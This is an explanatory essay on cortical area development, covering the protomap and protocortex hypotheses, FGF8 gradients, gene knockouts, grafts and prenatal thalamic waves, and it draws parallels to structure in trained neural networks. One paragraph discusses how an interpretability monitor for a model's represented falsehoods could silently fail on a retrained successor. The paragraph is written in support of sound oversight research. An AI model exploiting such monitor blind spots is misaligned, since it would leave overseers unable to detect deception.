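# Innate specification and learned specialization in the cortex, and what they suggest about AI models

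## Cortical areas, two accounts of their origin, and the question about AI

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In humans it makes up more than half of the brain's volume, according to *New insights into the development of the human cerebral cortex* (Molnár, Clowry and colleagues, 2019). Neuroscientists attribute much of perception, thought, language and voluntary movement to it. Different regions handle different functions, such as an early stage of vision, touch and the control of movement, and these regions lie in much the same arrangement in every member of a species.

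Developmental neuroscientists have long disagreed about how much genes determine the arrangement of cortical areas before any signal arrives from the senses, and how much it depends on input and experience. Large AI models also develop specialized internal parts that nobody designed, which raises a similar question about which of those parts would reappear if a developer trained such a model again.

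### The sheet and its areas

Most of the human cortex is neocortex, a tissue that only mammals have, and the dispute concerns this part. It holds on the order of 10 billion neurons in six layers parallel to the surface. Sur and Rubenstein, in *Patterning and Plasticity of the Cerebral Cortex* (2005), summarize the layers' wiring roughly as follows: layer 4 receives fibers from the thalamus, layers 2 and 3 send fibers to other parts of the cortex, layer 5 sends them to the brainstem and other structures below the cortex, and layer 6 sends them back to the thalamus.

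The cortex gets most of its sensory signals through the thalamus, a paired structure deep in the brain. The thalamus is made up of clusters of cells, called nuclei, that send signals to different areas. The lateral geniculate nucleus relays signals from the eyes to the primary visual cortex, the medial geniculate nucleus relays signals from the ears to the auditory cortex, and the ventrobasal complex relays touch signals to the somatosensory cortex.

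A cortical area is a region with its own cell make-up, connections and function. Anatomists first drew the borders between areas by staining slices of brain and finding where the layers changed in thickness or density. Some of the numbers they assigned are still in use. Area 17 is the primary visual cortex, or V1, and its neighbor, area 18, corresponds to the secondary visual cortex, or V2. The layout of the areas varies less between species than their proportions do. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Determinants of Neocortical Parcellation*, Rakic (1988) put V1 at 3 percent of the cortical surface in humans and more than 15 percent in monkeys.

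### From dividing cells to first experience

Cortical neurons arise outside the cortex. Most come from progenitors, dividing cells in a layer called the ventricular zone, which lines the fluid-filled ventricle inside the embryonic brain. Groups of cells at the edges of this tissue release patterning signals, molecules whose concentration varies with distance from the source, so a progenitor's chemical surroundings depend on its position. Progenitors respond by making more or less of certain transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off.

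A newborn neuron then climbs outward along a radial glial cell, whose long fiber spans the wall of the developing brain. The deep layers form first, and later neurons pass through them to settle on top. Rakic dated this process in rhesus monkeys by injecting radioactive thymidine, a DNA building block that cells take up when they copy their genome. A neuron born around the time of the injection stays labeled for life. The first cortical neurons appeared around day 40 of gestation and the last ones in V1 around day 100. None appeared in the two months before birth at day 165. For humans, he gave a span from day 40 to day 125, in a gestation of about 265 days. Rodents produce cortical neurons until about birth.

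Thalamic fibers arrive while cortical neurons are still forming. They stay in the subplate, a temporary layer under the cortex, until the layer 4 neurons they will contact have moved into position. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* (Qian, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) dates the fibers' arrival at the human cortex to 12 to 14 weeks of gestation, some weeks before the last cortical neurons form. Genetic specification and thalamic input therefore overlap in time.

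Input also includes more than experience. Sur and Rubenstein point out that spontaneous electrical activity is present in the cortex from the earliest stages of development, and a human fetus does not open its eyes until about week 26. Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori (2003), in *Generating the Cerebral Cortical Area Map*, discuss evidence that early thalamic fibers also supply a substance that makes progenitors divide faster. Removing the eyes, blocking electrical activity and cutting the thalamic fibers therefore take away three different things, although experimenters may describe the result of each as an effect of "input".

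### Rakic's protomap

Rakic's account starts from how neurons migrate. He regarded the ventricular zone as a mosaic of proliferative units, each of which sends its neurons along a shared glial path into one column of cortex. In a monkey fetus a column holds 80 to 120 neurons, and he estimated 15 to 20 million columns in all, including 2.5 to 3 million in V1. Neighboring units form neighboring columns, so any map among the progenitors would carry over to the cortex.

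The protomap hypothesis is that such a map exists. Regulatory genes, like those that give each segment of a fly's body its character, would divide the units into "a proto map of basic cytoarchitectonic areas" (cytoarchitectonic meaning defined by cell make-up), and each unit would then produce neurons already committed to one area. In 1988 this was a conjecture about genes that nobody had identified in the cortex. Some of the evidence for it was hard to explain if signals from the eye create the area. The basic pattern of connections from the lateral geniculate nucleus to V1 is present before the eye's light-sensitive receptor cells have been wired into the pathway, and the connections take up the right spatial order even in animals without eyes. Rakic also had good evidence that a neuron acquires its type (pyramidal or stellate, say) before it reaches its final position, but he warned that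 this does not establish when it acquires its area.

Rakic proposed a "third possibility" between rigid specification and specification by input, in which the units produce area-specific columns and input then reduces the number of columns that an area keeps. Two decades later, in *Decision by division*, Rakic, Ayoub and colleagues (2009) explained that he had chosen the prefix "proto" to stress that the early map is malleable. They still maintained that incoming fibers can act only on neurons that already have a specification.

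### O'Leary's protocortex

O'Leary put forward the rival account in *Do cortical areas emerge from a protocortex?* (1989), based on how alike the areas are. They share the same six layers, wiring plan and basic classes of neuron. They also have about the same number of neurons under a given patch of surface, except for V1, which in macaques has more than twice as many as other primary sensory areas.

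The young cortex is even more uniform. In a newborn rat, layer 5 neurons in every part of the cortex, including the visual cortex, grow axons toward the spinal cord. In the adult, only the sensorimotor areas have such axons, because neurons elsewhere survive but lose that branch and keep others. The barrels of rodents also emerge from a sheet that at first shows no trace of them. Barrels are clusters of layer 4 neurons in the somatosensory cortex, one per whisker, arranged in the same pattern as the whiskers on the snout. O'Leary concluded that the progenitors generate a fairly uniform structure, the protocortex, and that many features of the adult areas develop from it later, under influences that differ from place to place. His main candidate for these influences was thalamic input.

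Tracing studies seemed to support his case because they had found some sister neurons far apart in the cortex, and a map among progenitors would be lost if the neurons scattered as they migrated. This argument is now much weaker. Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori report that in rodents, most or all of the cells that move sideways are interneurons from outside the cortex, while the pyramidal neurons, which carry the cortex's output, travel radially as a protomap requires.

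O'Leary also allowed for some innate specification. He expected the protocortex to have regional differences from the start, whether gradual or abrupt, and thought that surface molecules probably help the fibers of each thalamic nucleus find the right region. He cautioned that when a piece of cortex takes on a new identity after surgery, this shows only that it was not irreversibly committed, and it may still have had a different identity before.

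### What the two accounts predict

The strong versions of the hypotheses, which neither author held, are easy to tell apart. In one, the progenitors contain all the information needed to generate the areas; in the other, the thalamic fibers impose areas on a uniform sheet of cortex.

| What the experimenter changes | Strong protomap | Strong protocortex |
|---|---|---|
| Patterning signals among the progenitors | Areas move, shrink or double, even without thalamic fibers | Areas stay as they were, unless the fibers also change course |
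| The location of a piece of young cortex | The piece develops as the area it came from | The piece develops as the area it now lies in |
| Thalamic input | Areas keep their identity, though details may suffer | Areas follow the new input, or fail to separate if there is none |

Their concessions narrow the disagreement between O'Leary and Rakic to what a region already is when the fibers reach it, which is much harder to test. Both discussed experiments in which surgeons remove the eyes of a monkey fetus. V1 (area 17) develops far smaller, and a strip that would have belonged to it seems to resemble area 18 instead. O'Leary concluded that the border had shifted and the strip had become area 18. Rakic leaned, on preliminary data, toward seeing the strip as a hybrid, with the genetic identity of area 17 and the connections of area 18. Choosing between these interpretations requires a marker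 of area identity that does not depend on input, and Rakic listed the marking of future borders before any fibers arrive among the unsolved problems.

Measurements of gene activity in human tissue support parts of both accounts. *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures* describes a partial early protomap, in which progenitors at the front and back poles of the fetal cortex differ from each other but show little sign of the many areas that will later lie between them. Qian and colleagues mapped the activity of 300 genes in more than 18 million individual cells in slices of fetal cortex. Most areas shaded into one another from front to back, but V1 and V2 were separated by an abrupt border at week 20. This border was absent at week 18, and ordinary stains do not reveal it at week 20.

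The border ran only through neurons that had finished migrating. Below them, the progenitors and migrating neurons looked the same on both sides, and a second method that was not limited to a chosen list of genes also found no difference there. This fits poorly with a strong protomap. Qian and colleagues suspect that the border is due to the thalamic fibers, which by week 20 have been in place for more than a month. But they observed tissue without intervening, so the evidence for the fibers' role comes from timing and animal experiments.

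### Neural networks in brief

An artificial neural network is a program that turns input numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for words, into output numbers by means of a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Its basic unit is also called a neuron, by a loose analogy. It multiplies each of its inputs *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function *f*:

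*output* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The neurons in an AI model form layers, and each layer works on the results of earlier ones. These layers do not correspond to the six layers of the cortex.

Large language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and most have a design called the transformer. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result back in. Some of these additions come from blocks of ordinary neurons, and others come from attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one.

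Training begins with random weights. The training program measures the network's error on a batch of examples, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes and moves to the next batch. A number called the random seed determines the starting weights and often the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed can reach nearly the same performance with weights that differ almost everywhere, so finding out what else differs requires repeated training runs.

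### Convergent and contingent structure

A structure is convergent if it reappears when someone repeats development or training under changed conditions, and contingent if it differs between repetitions even though performance is similar. A claim that a structure is convergent should specify which conditions changed, because an attention head with a certain function might reappear under every seed but disappear when the developer changes the training data.

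A brain structure can develop in the same place in every individual without being innate. V1 lies at the back of the brain in every normal monkey, which could be because genes specify it or because every monkey's eyes send the same kind of signal along the same route. Researchers therefore couldn't use the regularity of the cortical map to decide between the protomap and protocortex accounts, and had to change one factor while holding the others constant. Similarly, if a structure appears in a neural network under ten different random seeds, the cause may be the design, the data or the training objective, since all of these stayed the same.

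Two systems can also match in one respect and differ in another. Suppose two networks have learned to recognize street scenes, and both carry the information that a traffic light is red. They share that *content*. If one has a single neuron that responds only to red lights, while the other spreads the information over forty neurons that also respond to other things, they differ in *organization*, meaning how they divide up and compute what they represent. If both had a dedicated red-light neuron, computed in the same way, but one had it in layer 4 and the other in layer 9, they would differ only in *placement*.

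A neuron's position within an ordinary layer of an artificial neural network matters very little, because swapping two neurons along with all their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Position matters more in the cortex, where nerve fibers have to grow to a physical location.

These distinctions matter for AI safety because much safety research involves looking inside models. Suppose researchers find a pattern in one model's residual stream that accompanies statements the model represents as false, and they build a monitor that raises an alarm when the pattern appears. The developer then trains a successor. If only the placement has changed, the researchers only need to search for the pattern again and adjust the monitor. If the organization has changed, their search method may find nothing even though the information is still there. If the successor doesn't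 represent the falsehood of its statements at all, the original finding applied only to the earlier training run. In each case, a monitor reused without a fresh check could raise no alarm, which would look the same as good behavior by the successor.

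## Moving area borders by changing signals in the embryo

If progenitors already carry area identity, changing the patterning signals around them should move the areas. The obvious signal to change was the protein fibroblast growth factor 8 (FGF8), but mice that lack it die before they have a cortex. Fukuchi-Shimogori and Grove (2001), in *Neocortex patterning by the secreted signaling molecule FGF8*, avoided this problem by adding genes to a small patch of a mouse embryo's brain in the womb. The pups survived, and their cortical areas had moved.

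### Signaling centers and graded genes

A signaling center is a group of cells that releases patterning signals. The center at the front of the young cortex makes FGF8 and related proteins, such as FGF17. Another center, the cortical hem, lies along the midline next to the future hippocampus and makes proteins of the Wnt and BMP families.

These signals have different roles. The protein Wnt3a probably makes nearby progenitors divide rather than turning cells into hippocampus. Mice without Wnt3a have almost no hippocampus, but when Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori added extra Wnt3a, the hemisphere grew larger and no hippocampal cells appeared in new places. FGF8 is the best candidate for a signal that specifies cells' positions along the front-to-back axis.

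At least four transcription factors have graded levels across the young cortex. Stocker and O’Leary (2016), in *Emx1 Is Required for Neocortical Area Patterning*, place the highest levels of Emx2 at the back near the midline, COUP-TFI at the back and side, and Pax6 and Sp8 at the front and side. (Newer papers call the COUP-TFI gene *NR2F1*.) FGF8 accounts for part of this arrangement because it raises Sp8 and lowers Emx2 and COUP-TFI, according to *The microRNA miR-21 Is a Mediator of FGF8 Action*, while Wnt and BMP proteins from the hem raise Emx2 and COUP-TFI. Pax6 hardly responds to FGF8, so its gradient must have some other cause.

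The transcription factors in turn control the genes that give an area its cell types and attract its nerve fibers. They can also affect the signals that control them. The transcription factor Sp8 and the signal FGF8 raise each other's levels, but extra Sp8 moves areas in the opposite direction from extra FGF8, according to *Sp8 exhibits reciprocal induction with Fgf8 but has an opposing effect*.

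### Where a border falls

A smooth signal can produce a border if cells switch a gene on only above a certain concentration. Suppose FGF8 has the concentration *C*₀ at its source and thins out exponentially with distance *x*:

*C*(*x*) = *C*₀ · exp(−*x*/λ)

Here λ is the distance over which the concentration falls to about 37 percent. A gene that needs at least the concentration θ is active from the source to the point where *C*(*x*) = θ, so its border lies at

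*x* = λ · ln(*C*₀/θ)

If λ is 1 mm, a round number for illustration, and the source is four times as strong as the threshold, the border lies at 1 mm · ln 4, or 1.39 mm. Doubling the source moves the border to 1 mm · ln 8, or 2.08 mm, so the region in front of it grows by half and the region behind it shrinks. Cutting the original source by 80 percent leaves the signal below the threshold everywhere, and the front region disappears.

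It also follows that doubling the source moves every border by the same 0.69 mm, whatever its threshold. A region between two borders should therefore slide backward without changing its width.

The real distances are much shorter. *FGF8 acts as a classic diffusible morphogen* measured FGF8 by staining mouse embryos at day 9.5 of gestation. (A morphogen is a signal that spreads through a tissue and has different effects at different concentrations.) The stain's brightness was level at the front of the sheet, then halved about every 45 micrometers, or roughly 10 cell widths. The whole sheet was only 75 to 80 cells long. If brightness is a fair measure of concentration, doubling the source would move a border by about an eighth of the sheet, and later growth would turn that into a large shift. At day 10.5, when the sheet was longer, the halving distance was about 100 micrometers.

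This early patterning also helps explain how the same signal could work in a large brain. At 35 days of gestation, the human cortical sheet is about half a millimeter long, close to the length of the mouse's at the equivalent stage, although the adult human cortex has about a thousand times the surface area.

FGF8 could still act only near the front, with other molecules relaying its effect. To test this, the same team created new FGF8 sources elsewhere in the sheet. In all nine brains, three genes that respond to FGF8 turned on in nested zones around the new source, each reaching a different distance. The team also gave progenitors in the middle and back of the sheet a defective receptor, which binds FGF8 but triggers no response in the cell. In eight of ten brains, gene activity typical of the back spread forward into the treated patches, and the change matched the patches in position and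 size. The receptor can also bind other FGF proteins, but of these only FGF17 is known to affect areas, and its effect is weaker than FGF8's.

### More, less and misplaced FGF8

Fukuchi-Shimogori and Grove used electric pulses to drive DNA into progenitors on day 11.5, shortly after the first cortical neurons form. In some embryos, the DNA produced extra FGF8 at the front. In others, it produced a loose piece of an FGF receptor, which binds the FGF8 before it can act on cells. A third group received a new source of FGF8 at the back. After birth, they located the areas by gene activity, cell make-up and the whisker barrels.

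Extra FGF8 at the front enlarged the areas there and shrank those behind them. The barrels, which normally lie near the middle of the hemisphere, moved into its back half with extra FGF8 and into its front half with less.

The new source at the back gave some mice extra barrels that merged with the rear edge of the normal set, and several had a separate second patch of barrels. This patch resembled the part of the map for the large whiskers and seemed to be a mirror image of the original. A gradient explains the reversal well. With a source at each end, the concentration falls from the front to a low point and then rises toward the back, so the intermediate concentrations occur twice, the second time in reverse order.

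A change among the progenitors led nerve fibers from the thalamus to grow into the extra barrels. The experimenters had changed only the cortex, and the thalamus appeared to have its usual number of whisker clusters. The fibers may still have helped form the new patch once they arrived, as the protocortex hypothesis says they form the normal one.

The fibers probably did contribute something. In preliminary experiments, destroying a whisker's follicle in the first days of life removed the matching barrel from both the original and duplicate maps. The signal in the embryo could thus change the whisker map's placement, and even the number of copies, while much of its organization stayed the same. The division into barrels still depended on intact input from the whiskers.

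Individual barrels became shorter from front to back when FGF8 increased and longer when it decreased, whereas the simple formula predicts that they would move without changing length. Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori inferred that the treatment changed the steepness of whatever fine gradient the cells respond to. This would mean either that λ changed as well as *C*₀, or that the cells respond to a later gradient that FGF8 controls indirectly.

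The effect of FGF8 depends on the cells that receive it, and the signal itself contains no plan of a whisker map. A misplaced source produces midbrain structures at the back of the embryonic region that gives rise to the thalamus. At the back of the young cortex, it produces more cortex, because the cells there have already become cortical. In UChicago Medicine's *A new model of cerebral cortex development* (2001), Grove suggested that evolution might have added areas in a similar way, by altering a single signal that acts on existing cells.

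Mutant mice confirm that FGF8 has this role at its natural source. *Molecular regionalization of the neocortex is disrupted in Fgf8 hypomorphic mutants* describes mice that make much less FGF8 than normal. Regions of gene activity shifted forward, and in some severe cases a frontal region vanished, as the formula predicts. Yet in newborns the thalamic fibers still ran to their normal places. Mice without the genes *Ebf1* or *Dlx1/2* have the reverse mismatch, with displaced fibers but a normal pattern of gene activity.

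Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori proposed that signals along the route guide the fibers at first and that signals in the cortex redirect them after birth. This would reconcile the results from the mutants with those of the 2001 experiment, in which the mice were older. It predicts that displaced fibers in the *Ebf1* and *Dlx1/2* mutants would eventually reach their proper targets, but this can't be tested in these mice because they die at birth.

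FGF8 also makes tissue grow, so growth is another possible explanation for the moving borders. If the front of the cortex were missing, vision might take up a larger share of what remained. Findings in mice with one working copy of the FGF8 gene and none of the FGF17 gene are evidence against this explanation. These mice had a smaller cortex than normal and a much smaller frontal region, but their V1 was larger in absolute terms.

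### Removing the transcription factors

Loss of Emx2, the factor concentrated at the back, expands the front regions and shrinks the rear ones. Loss of Pax6 shifts gene activity the other way. Both mutations also disturb the signaling centers. Mice without Emx2 have an enlarged source of FGF8, which alone could produce much of the shift, and mice without Pax6 lose a probable signaling center on the outer edge of the cortex. Removing either gene from the whole embryo therefore cannot show whether Emx2 directly makes cortex posterior or Pax6 directly makes it anterior.

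Another difficulty is that researchers examined the Emx2 and Pax6 mutants just before birth, when regions of gene activity exist but most of the features that define mature areas do not. Examining animals this early can miss changes in their areas. Several groups studied mice without Emx1, a close relative of Emx2, around birth and found no effect on area patterning. Stocker and O'Leary examined such mice a week after birth and found that V1 took up about a fifth less of the cortex than normal, and the frontal and motor areas about a fifth more.

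Changing COUP-TFI moved the borders most. Tocco, Bertacchi and Studer (2021), in *Structural and Functional Aspects of the Neurodevelopmental Gene NR2F1*, describe how the interpretation changed as the experiments improved. In the first mutants, which lacked the gene everywhere, the cortex seemed to have no clear areas. But thalamic fibers had also failed to reach layer 4, and most of the animals died around birth, so the problem with the fibers might have caused the apparent loss of areas.

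Later experimenters deleted the gene only in the cortex and left the thalamus intact. These mice lived long enough to form mature areas. The visual, auditory and somatosensory areas were present, but they were drastically smaller and lay toward the back, and an enlarged motor area filled the space they normally occupy. The total surface area of the cortex did not change. A miniature set of barrels still formed, with the right gene activity and fibers. The areas also kept their positions relative to one another, so their order is convergent under a change that greatly alters their sizes.

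Deleting COUP-TFI only in neurons that had finished dividing had much the same effect as deleting it in progenitors. Restoring it only in those neurons, in mice that otherwise lacked it, brought back the tissue's somatosensory identity and its orderly connections from the thalamus. These results are hard to reconcile with Rakic's claim that neurons are already committed to an area when the progenitors produce them. The progenitors may well have a map, but young neurons still need at least one of its genes to take on the identity of the right area.

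### Cortex without thalamic fibers

In all the surviving mice described so far, thalamic fibers reached the cortex. *Early neocortical regionalization in the absence of thalamic innervation* (Miyashita-Lin, Hevner and colleagues, 1999) tested whether regional differences can arise without these fibers by studying mice that lack *Gbx2*, a gene the thalamus needs to develop. The thalamus developed abnormally in these mice and its fibers did not reach the cortex, but the cortex still had the broad regions of gene activity that foreshadow the areas. Mice lacking another gene, *Mash1*, gave a similar result.

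Experiments on isolated tissue support the same conclusion. Researchers cut out pieces of mouse cortex around the time the first neurons form and kept them alive in a dish. A genetic marker of somatosensory cortex switched on in the correct part of the tissue, as did markers of the hippocampus, with clear edges. The tissue must already have contained fairly precise information about position when it was removed.

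This rules out the idea that the cortex is blank until the thalamus divides it. It does not show that whole areas can develop without the thalamus, because a region of gene activity is not yet a cortical area, and the *Gbx2* mutants die at birth, before barrels form and before most differences in cell make-up appear. Fukuchi-Shimogori and Grove moved areas by changing FGF8 in brains that had thalamic fibers, while the *Gbx2* mutants lacked the fibers but had normal signals in the cortex. A full test of the strong protomap would have to change the signals in a brain without thalamic fibers.

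### Area identity in human fetal cells

Nobody can repeat these experiments in human fetuses, so researchers look for traces of the same process in gene activity. *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures* (Bhaduri, Sandoval-Espinosa and colleagues, 2021) uses tissue from 13 individuals at roughly 14 to 25 weeks of gestation. The researchers sampled six future areas, from the prefrontal cortex at the front to V1 at the back, and measured gene activity in about 387,000 single cells.

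They followed the cell lineage that produces excitatory neurons, which activate other neurons and make up most of the cortex. The lineage begins with radial glia, which are both progenitors and the routes that new neurons climb. Many radial glia produce intermediate progenitors, which produce neurons. The partial protomap described earlier, a contrast between the front and back poles, was already present in radial glia early in the second trimester. Intermediate progenitors resembled the neurons of their own area, which suggests that part of a neuron's area identity is present before the final cell division that produces it. The neurons had the most specific markers.

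Few of the genes that marked an area in radial glia still marked it in neurons, and the fetal markers overlapped little with those of adult cortex. *The protomap is propagated to cortical plate neurons* (Elsen, Hodge and colleagues, 2013) likewise reports different maps of gene activity in the radial glia, intermediate progenitors and neurons of mice. The original protomap idea must at least be amended to say that different genes make up the map at each stage.

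In the 2025 atlas by Qian and colleagues, the border between V1 and V2 did not extend to the progenitors. This is compatible with the earlier atlas, in which the strongest contrast was between opposite ends of the cortex. V1 and V2 are neighbors, and progenitors could differ between front and back without containing that particular border. The earlier atlas could not have located it, because the samples were separate blocks of tissue, dissected before the areas had visible boundaries.

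There is little causal evidence from humans. About 100 people have been diagnosed with a syndrome in which one copy of *NR2F1*, the gene for COUP-TFI, does not work. Many have poor vision and intellectual disability, and brain scans of six patients showed abnormal folds toward the back and side of the cortex. According to Tocco and colleagues, it is not yet known whether the patients' cortical areas have shifted.

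Researchers can experiment directly on organoids, which are clumps of human brain tissue grown from stem cells. In *FGF8-mediated gene regulation affects regional identity in human cerebral organoids*, added FGF8 lowered the activity of *NR2F1*, as it does in mice, but had little effect on which fetal area the tissue resembled overall. The researchers suggest placing an FGF8 source at one end of the organoid to better imitate the natural gradient.

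### From broad regions to areas

In *Development and Arealization of the Cerebral Cortex* (2019), Cadwell, Bhaduri and colleagues combine the protomap and protocortex accounts in a model they call serial homology. Anatomists use this term for repeated body parts that share a developmental program, such as vertebrae, which are built alike but differ between neck and tail. In their model, cortical areas are likewise variations on one template. Genetic programs and local signals first modify the template to form a few broad "proto-regions". Neural activity, including activity from the thalamus, then refines these into areas with sharp borders.

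The early part of the model fits the evidence well. It explains the contrast between the poles in the fetal atlas, and why a missing transcription factor can turn would-be somatosensory cortex into something resembling motor cortex. The claim about sharp borders is less secure. The isolated pieces of mouse cortex formed clear edges without any input, and in 2003 Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori saw little or no direct evidence that thalamic fibers sharpen borders in normal development. There is better evidence that activity affects the size of areas. *Sensory modality-specific wiring of thalamocortical circuits* (Guillamón-Vivancos, Aníbal-Martínez and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which more frequent spontaneous waves of activity in the thalamus enlarged the corresponding primary areas.

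Gradients alone do not explain the number of areas. The measured concentration of FGF8 halves seven or eight times between the front and back of the sheet. Cells in some tissues respond differently when a concentration merely doubles, so this gradient might distinguish about eight zones, far fewer than the scores of areas in a mammalian cortex. A second gradient, from the midline outward, would allow many more combinations of concentrations, but researchers don't yet know which combinations specify which areas.

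How area borders become sharp is a separate question from where they form. In the spinal cord, pairs of transcription factors suppress each other until a clean boundary forms between them. In the cortex, Emx2 and Pax6 have opposing gradients, but these do not steepen into a common border during development. COUP-TFI has a comparatively sharp edge and may help sharpen area borders. Interactions between neighboring cells can also turn smooth differences into sharp ones.

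Even in adults, differences in gene activity are often more gradual than differences in function. Nano, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cortical Cartography*, suggest that gene activity could first set up an area's connections and electrical properties and then fade. If so, measuring gene activity in adults would underestimate how much genes had contributed to the map, and experiments that change the embryo would be a better guide.

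## Transplanted cortex and missing sensory input

The cortex has regional differences before thalamic fibers reach it, but these might be only tendencies that a new location or a new input can override. In the 1980s, O'Leary and Stanfield used rats to test the effect of location. They cut pieces of visual cortex from fetuses on day 17 of gestation, a few days before birth, and transplanted them into the motor region of newborns. Other newborns received motor cortex in their visual region.

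### Cortex in a new place

The visual neurons transplanted into the motor region permanently kept the spinal axons that visual cortex normally loses. The motor neurons transplanted into the visual region grew spinal axons and then lost them, but kept a connection to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure to which motor cortex normally connects only temporarily and visual cortex permanently.

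O'Leary and Stanfield traced these connections with two dyes that travel up an axon to its cell body. In adult rats, dye injected on the route to the spinal cord no longer reached the transplanted motor neurons, but dye injected into the colliculus did. The neurons had therefore survived and lost only their spinal axons. The grafts' connections to and from the thalamus and the opposite hemisphere were also like those of the surrounding tissue.

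The best-known graft experiment tested whether visual cortex could form whisker barrels. A grant summary on Grantome describes a plan to transplant visual or motor cortex from late fetuses into the whisker region of newborn rats, then stain the tissue to look for barrels. O'Leary mentioned a first result in 1989, and Schlaggar and O'Leary published the experiment in 1991. After thalamic fibers grew into the transplanted visual cortex, it developed clusters resembling barrels, which visual cortex never has in its usual place.

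The pattern of the barrels comes from the snout, though, so the graft did not have to generate it. The whiskers' arrangement recurs in the brainstem and thalamus, and thalamic fibers carry it to the cortex. O'Leary noted that inbred mice with extra whiskers form extra barrels if enough nerve fibers supply the extra whiskers. The transplanted tissue only had to let the fibers arrange themselves and then respond to them. *Fate and freedom in developing neocortical circuits* (2017) points out that nobody had examined the neurons in these grafts individually or measured their gene activity, so the neurons may have kept much of their visual identity.

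Other grafts kept the identity of their origin, and the age of the donor explains part of the difference. Barbe and Levitt (1991) used a surface molecule that marks limbic cortex, a set of regions involved in emotion and memory. Sensorimotor tissue from rat embryos could still acquire this marker when transplanted into limbic cortex if it was taken on day 12, before the first cortical neurons form. Tissue taken on day 14 or later generally developed according to its origin. Cohen-Tannoudji, Babinet and Wassef (1994) found that mouse cortex commits similarly early. Somatosensory tissue taken on day 13.5 later switched on a somatosensory marker wherever they put it in a newborn's cortex.

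O'Leary had expected any commitment to happen this late. When experimenters fuse very early embryos of two mouse strains, the cells of both strains end up scattered through the cortex. Progenitors must therefore keep mixing until close to when the first neurons form, so a map among them could not last before then.

But donor age can't explain the barrels, because that tissue came from even older donors. The experimenters also measured different things. Barbe and Levitt looked for molecular markers, as did Cohen-Tannoudji's team, while O'Leary's group looked at axons and how cells were grouped. A neuron could keep a gene marker from its place of birth and still adopt the connections of its new neighbors, so these results contradict each other only if an area's identity is a single property that a neuron either has or lacks.

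Some grafts also kept their connections. *Fate and freedom* describes neurons, grown from embryonic stem cells, that had the markers and connections of visual cortex after being transplanted into motor cortex. *Pluripotent Stem Cells for Brain Repair* reports that in adult mice with damaged visual cortex, such neurons sent long axons to the usual targets of the visual cortex, but not when placed in motor cortex. Fetal tissue also had to match the site of the damage. However, an adult brain is a poor test of the protocortex hypothesis because its thalamic fibers are already in place and can't grow into a graft as they do in a newborn.

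### Without fibers from the thalamus

The *Gbx2* mutants, which lack these thalamic axons, die too early for researchers to see what happens to individual areas. Chou and colleagues (2013) removed the axons by another genetic method and found that the differences in gene activity that normally distinguish V1 from the secondary visual areas had disappeared.

A similar change occurs in the somatosensory cortex, which receives fibers from two thalamic nuclei. The first-order nucleus relays signals from the whiskers, and the higher-order nucleus gets much of its input from the cortex itself. In their review, Guillamón-Vivancos and colleagues describe experiments that removed the first-order nucleus in mice. Fibers from the higher-order nucleus grew into layer 4 instead, and the neurons there took on the gene activity and responses of that nucleus's usual targets. They conclude that thalamic fibers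 control the distinction between primary and higher-order areas of the same sense.

In the thalamus too, the higher-order pattern of gene activity seems to appear first, although first-order and higher-order neurons form at the same time. *Developmental emergence of first- and higher-order thalamic neuron molecular identities* (Lo Giudice, Wagener and colleagues, 2024) measured gene activity in about 19,000 cells from embryonic mice. The two types become clearly distinct by day 16, about when sensory fibers from the hindbrain reach the first-order nuclei. This timing suggests that input may help create the first-order type. Removing the eyes after birth did prevent the visual relay's excitatory neurons from maturing normally, though its inhibitory neurons still matured.

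### Activity before birth

Thalamic fibers carry signals well before an animal can see or use its whiskers. Moreno-Juan, Filipchuk and colleagues (2017) recorded slow waves of calcium, a sign of electrical activity, in slices of mouse thalamus (*Prenatal thalamic waves regulate cortical area size prior to sensory processing*). The waves occurred about once every five minutes from day 14.5 of gestation until two days after birth. They spread between the nuclei for vision, touch and hearing, and traveled along the thalamic fibers to the cortex.

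The researchers removed both eyes from embryos on day 14.5, before any fibers from the eyes had reached the thalamus. After birth, V1 was a third smaller than normal, the primary somatosensory cortex, S1, was 14 percent larger, and the auditory cortex was unchanged. To test whether S1 grew because blind pups used their whiskers more, the researchers trimmed the whiskers every day from birth, and the barrel region still grew larger. The thalamic nucleus for the whiskers had not grown, but it produced waves almost twice as often, at 0.29 per minute instead of 0.16.

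To test whether waves could change an area's size in animals with intact ears, eyes and whiskers, the team gave neurons in the auditory nucleus an extra potassium channel, which makes a cell harder to activate. This stopped waves from starting there. The primary auditory cortex shrank by 52 percent and S1 grew by 12 percent. The whisker nucleus again had more frequent waves, but its individual neurons were no more active than before, which suggests that S1 grew because of their synchrony.

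The effect on the auditory cortex is harder to interpret because the extra channel also left fewer cells in the auditory nucleus active between waves. Losing the waves and losing some of this other activity may both have contributed to the shrinkage.

The gene *Rorβ* may link the waves to the size of S1. It became more active in the whisker nucleus after either treatment, and it makes thalamic axons branch more. Mice without the gene had an 18 percent smaller barrel region. But the deletion also removed *Rorβ* from the cortex, where layer 4 neurons normally express it, so the result does not prove that the gene's activity in the thalamus controls the region's size.

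A different mechanism may operate after birth. *Shifts in Developmental Timing, and Not Increased Levels of Experience-Dependent Neuronal Activity* (Fetter-Pruneda, Geovannini-Acuña and colleagues, 2013) attributed the larger barrels in rats blinded at birth to a change in developmental timing. Barrels form early in these rats, and a drug that restores the normal timing prevents the expansion.

Early activity also affects which sense an area responds to. Guillamón-Vivancos and colleagues report that touching the whiskers of a mouse embryo activates the visual cortex as well as S1. The signal reaches the visual cortex through the superior colliculus and then the visual thalamus. Around birth, spontaneous waves from the retina reorganize the circuits in the colliculus, and touch then activates only S1. Blocking the retinal waves or removing the fibers from the eyes delays this separation. The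 visual thalamus sends fibers to V1 throughout, so the change is in the signal those fibers carry.

### Monkeys without eyes

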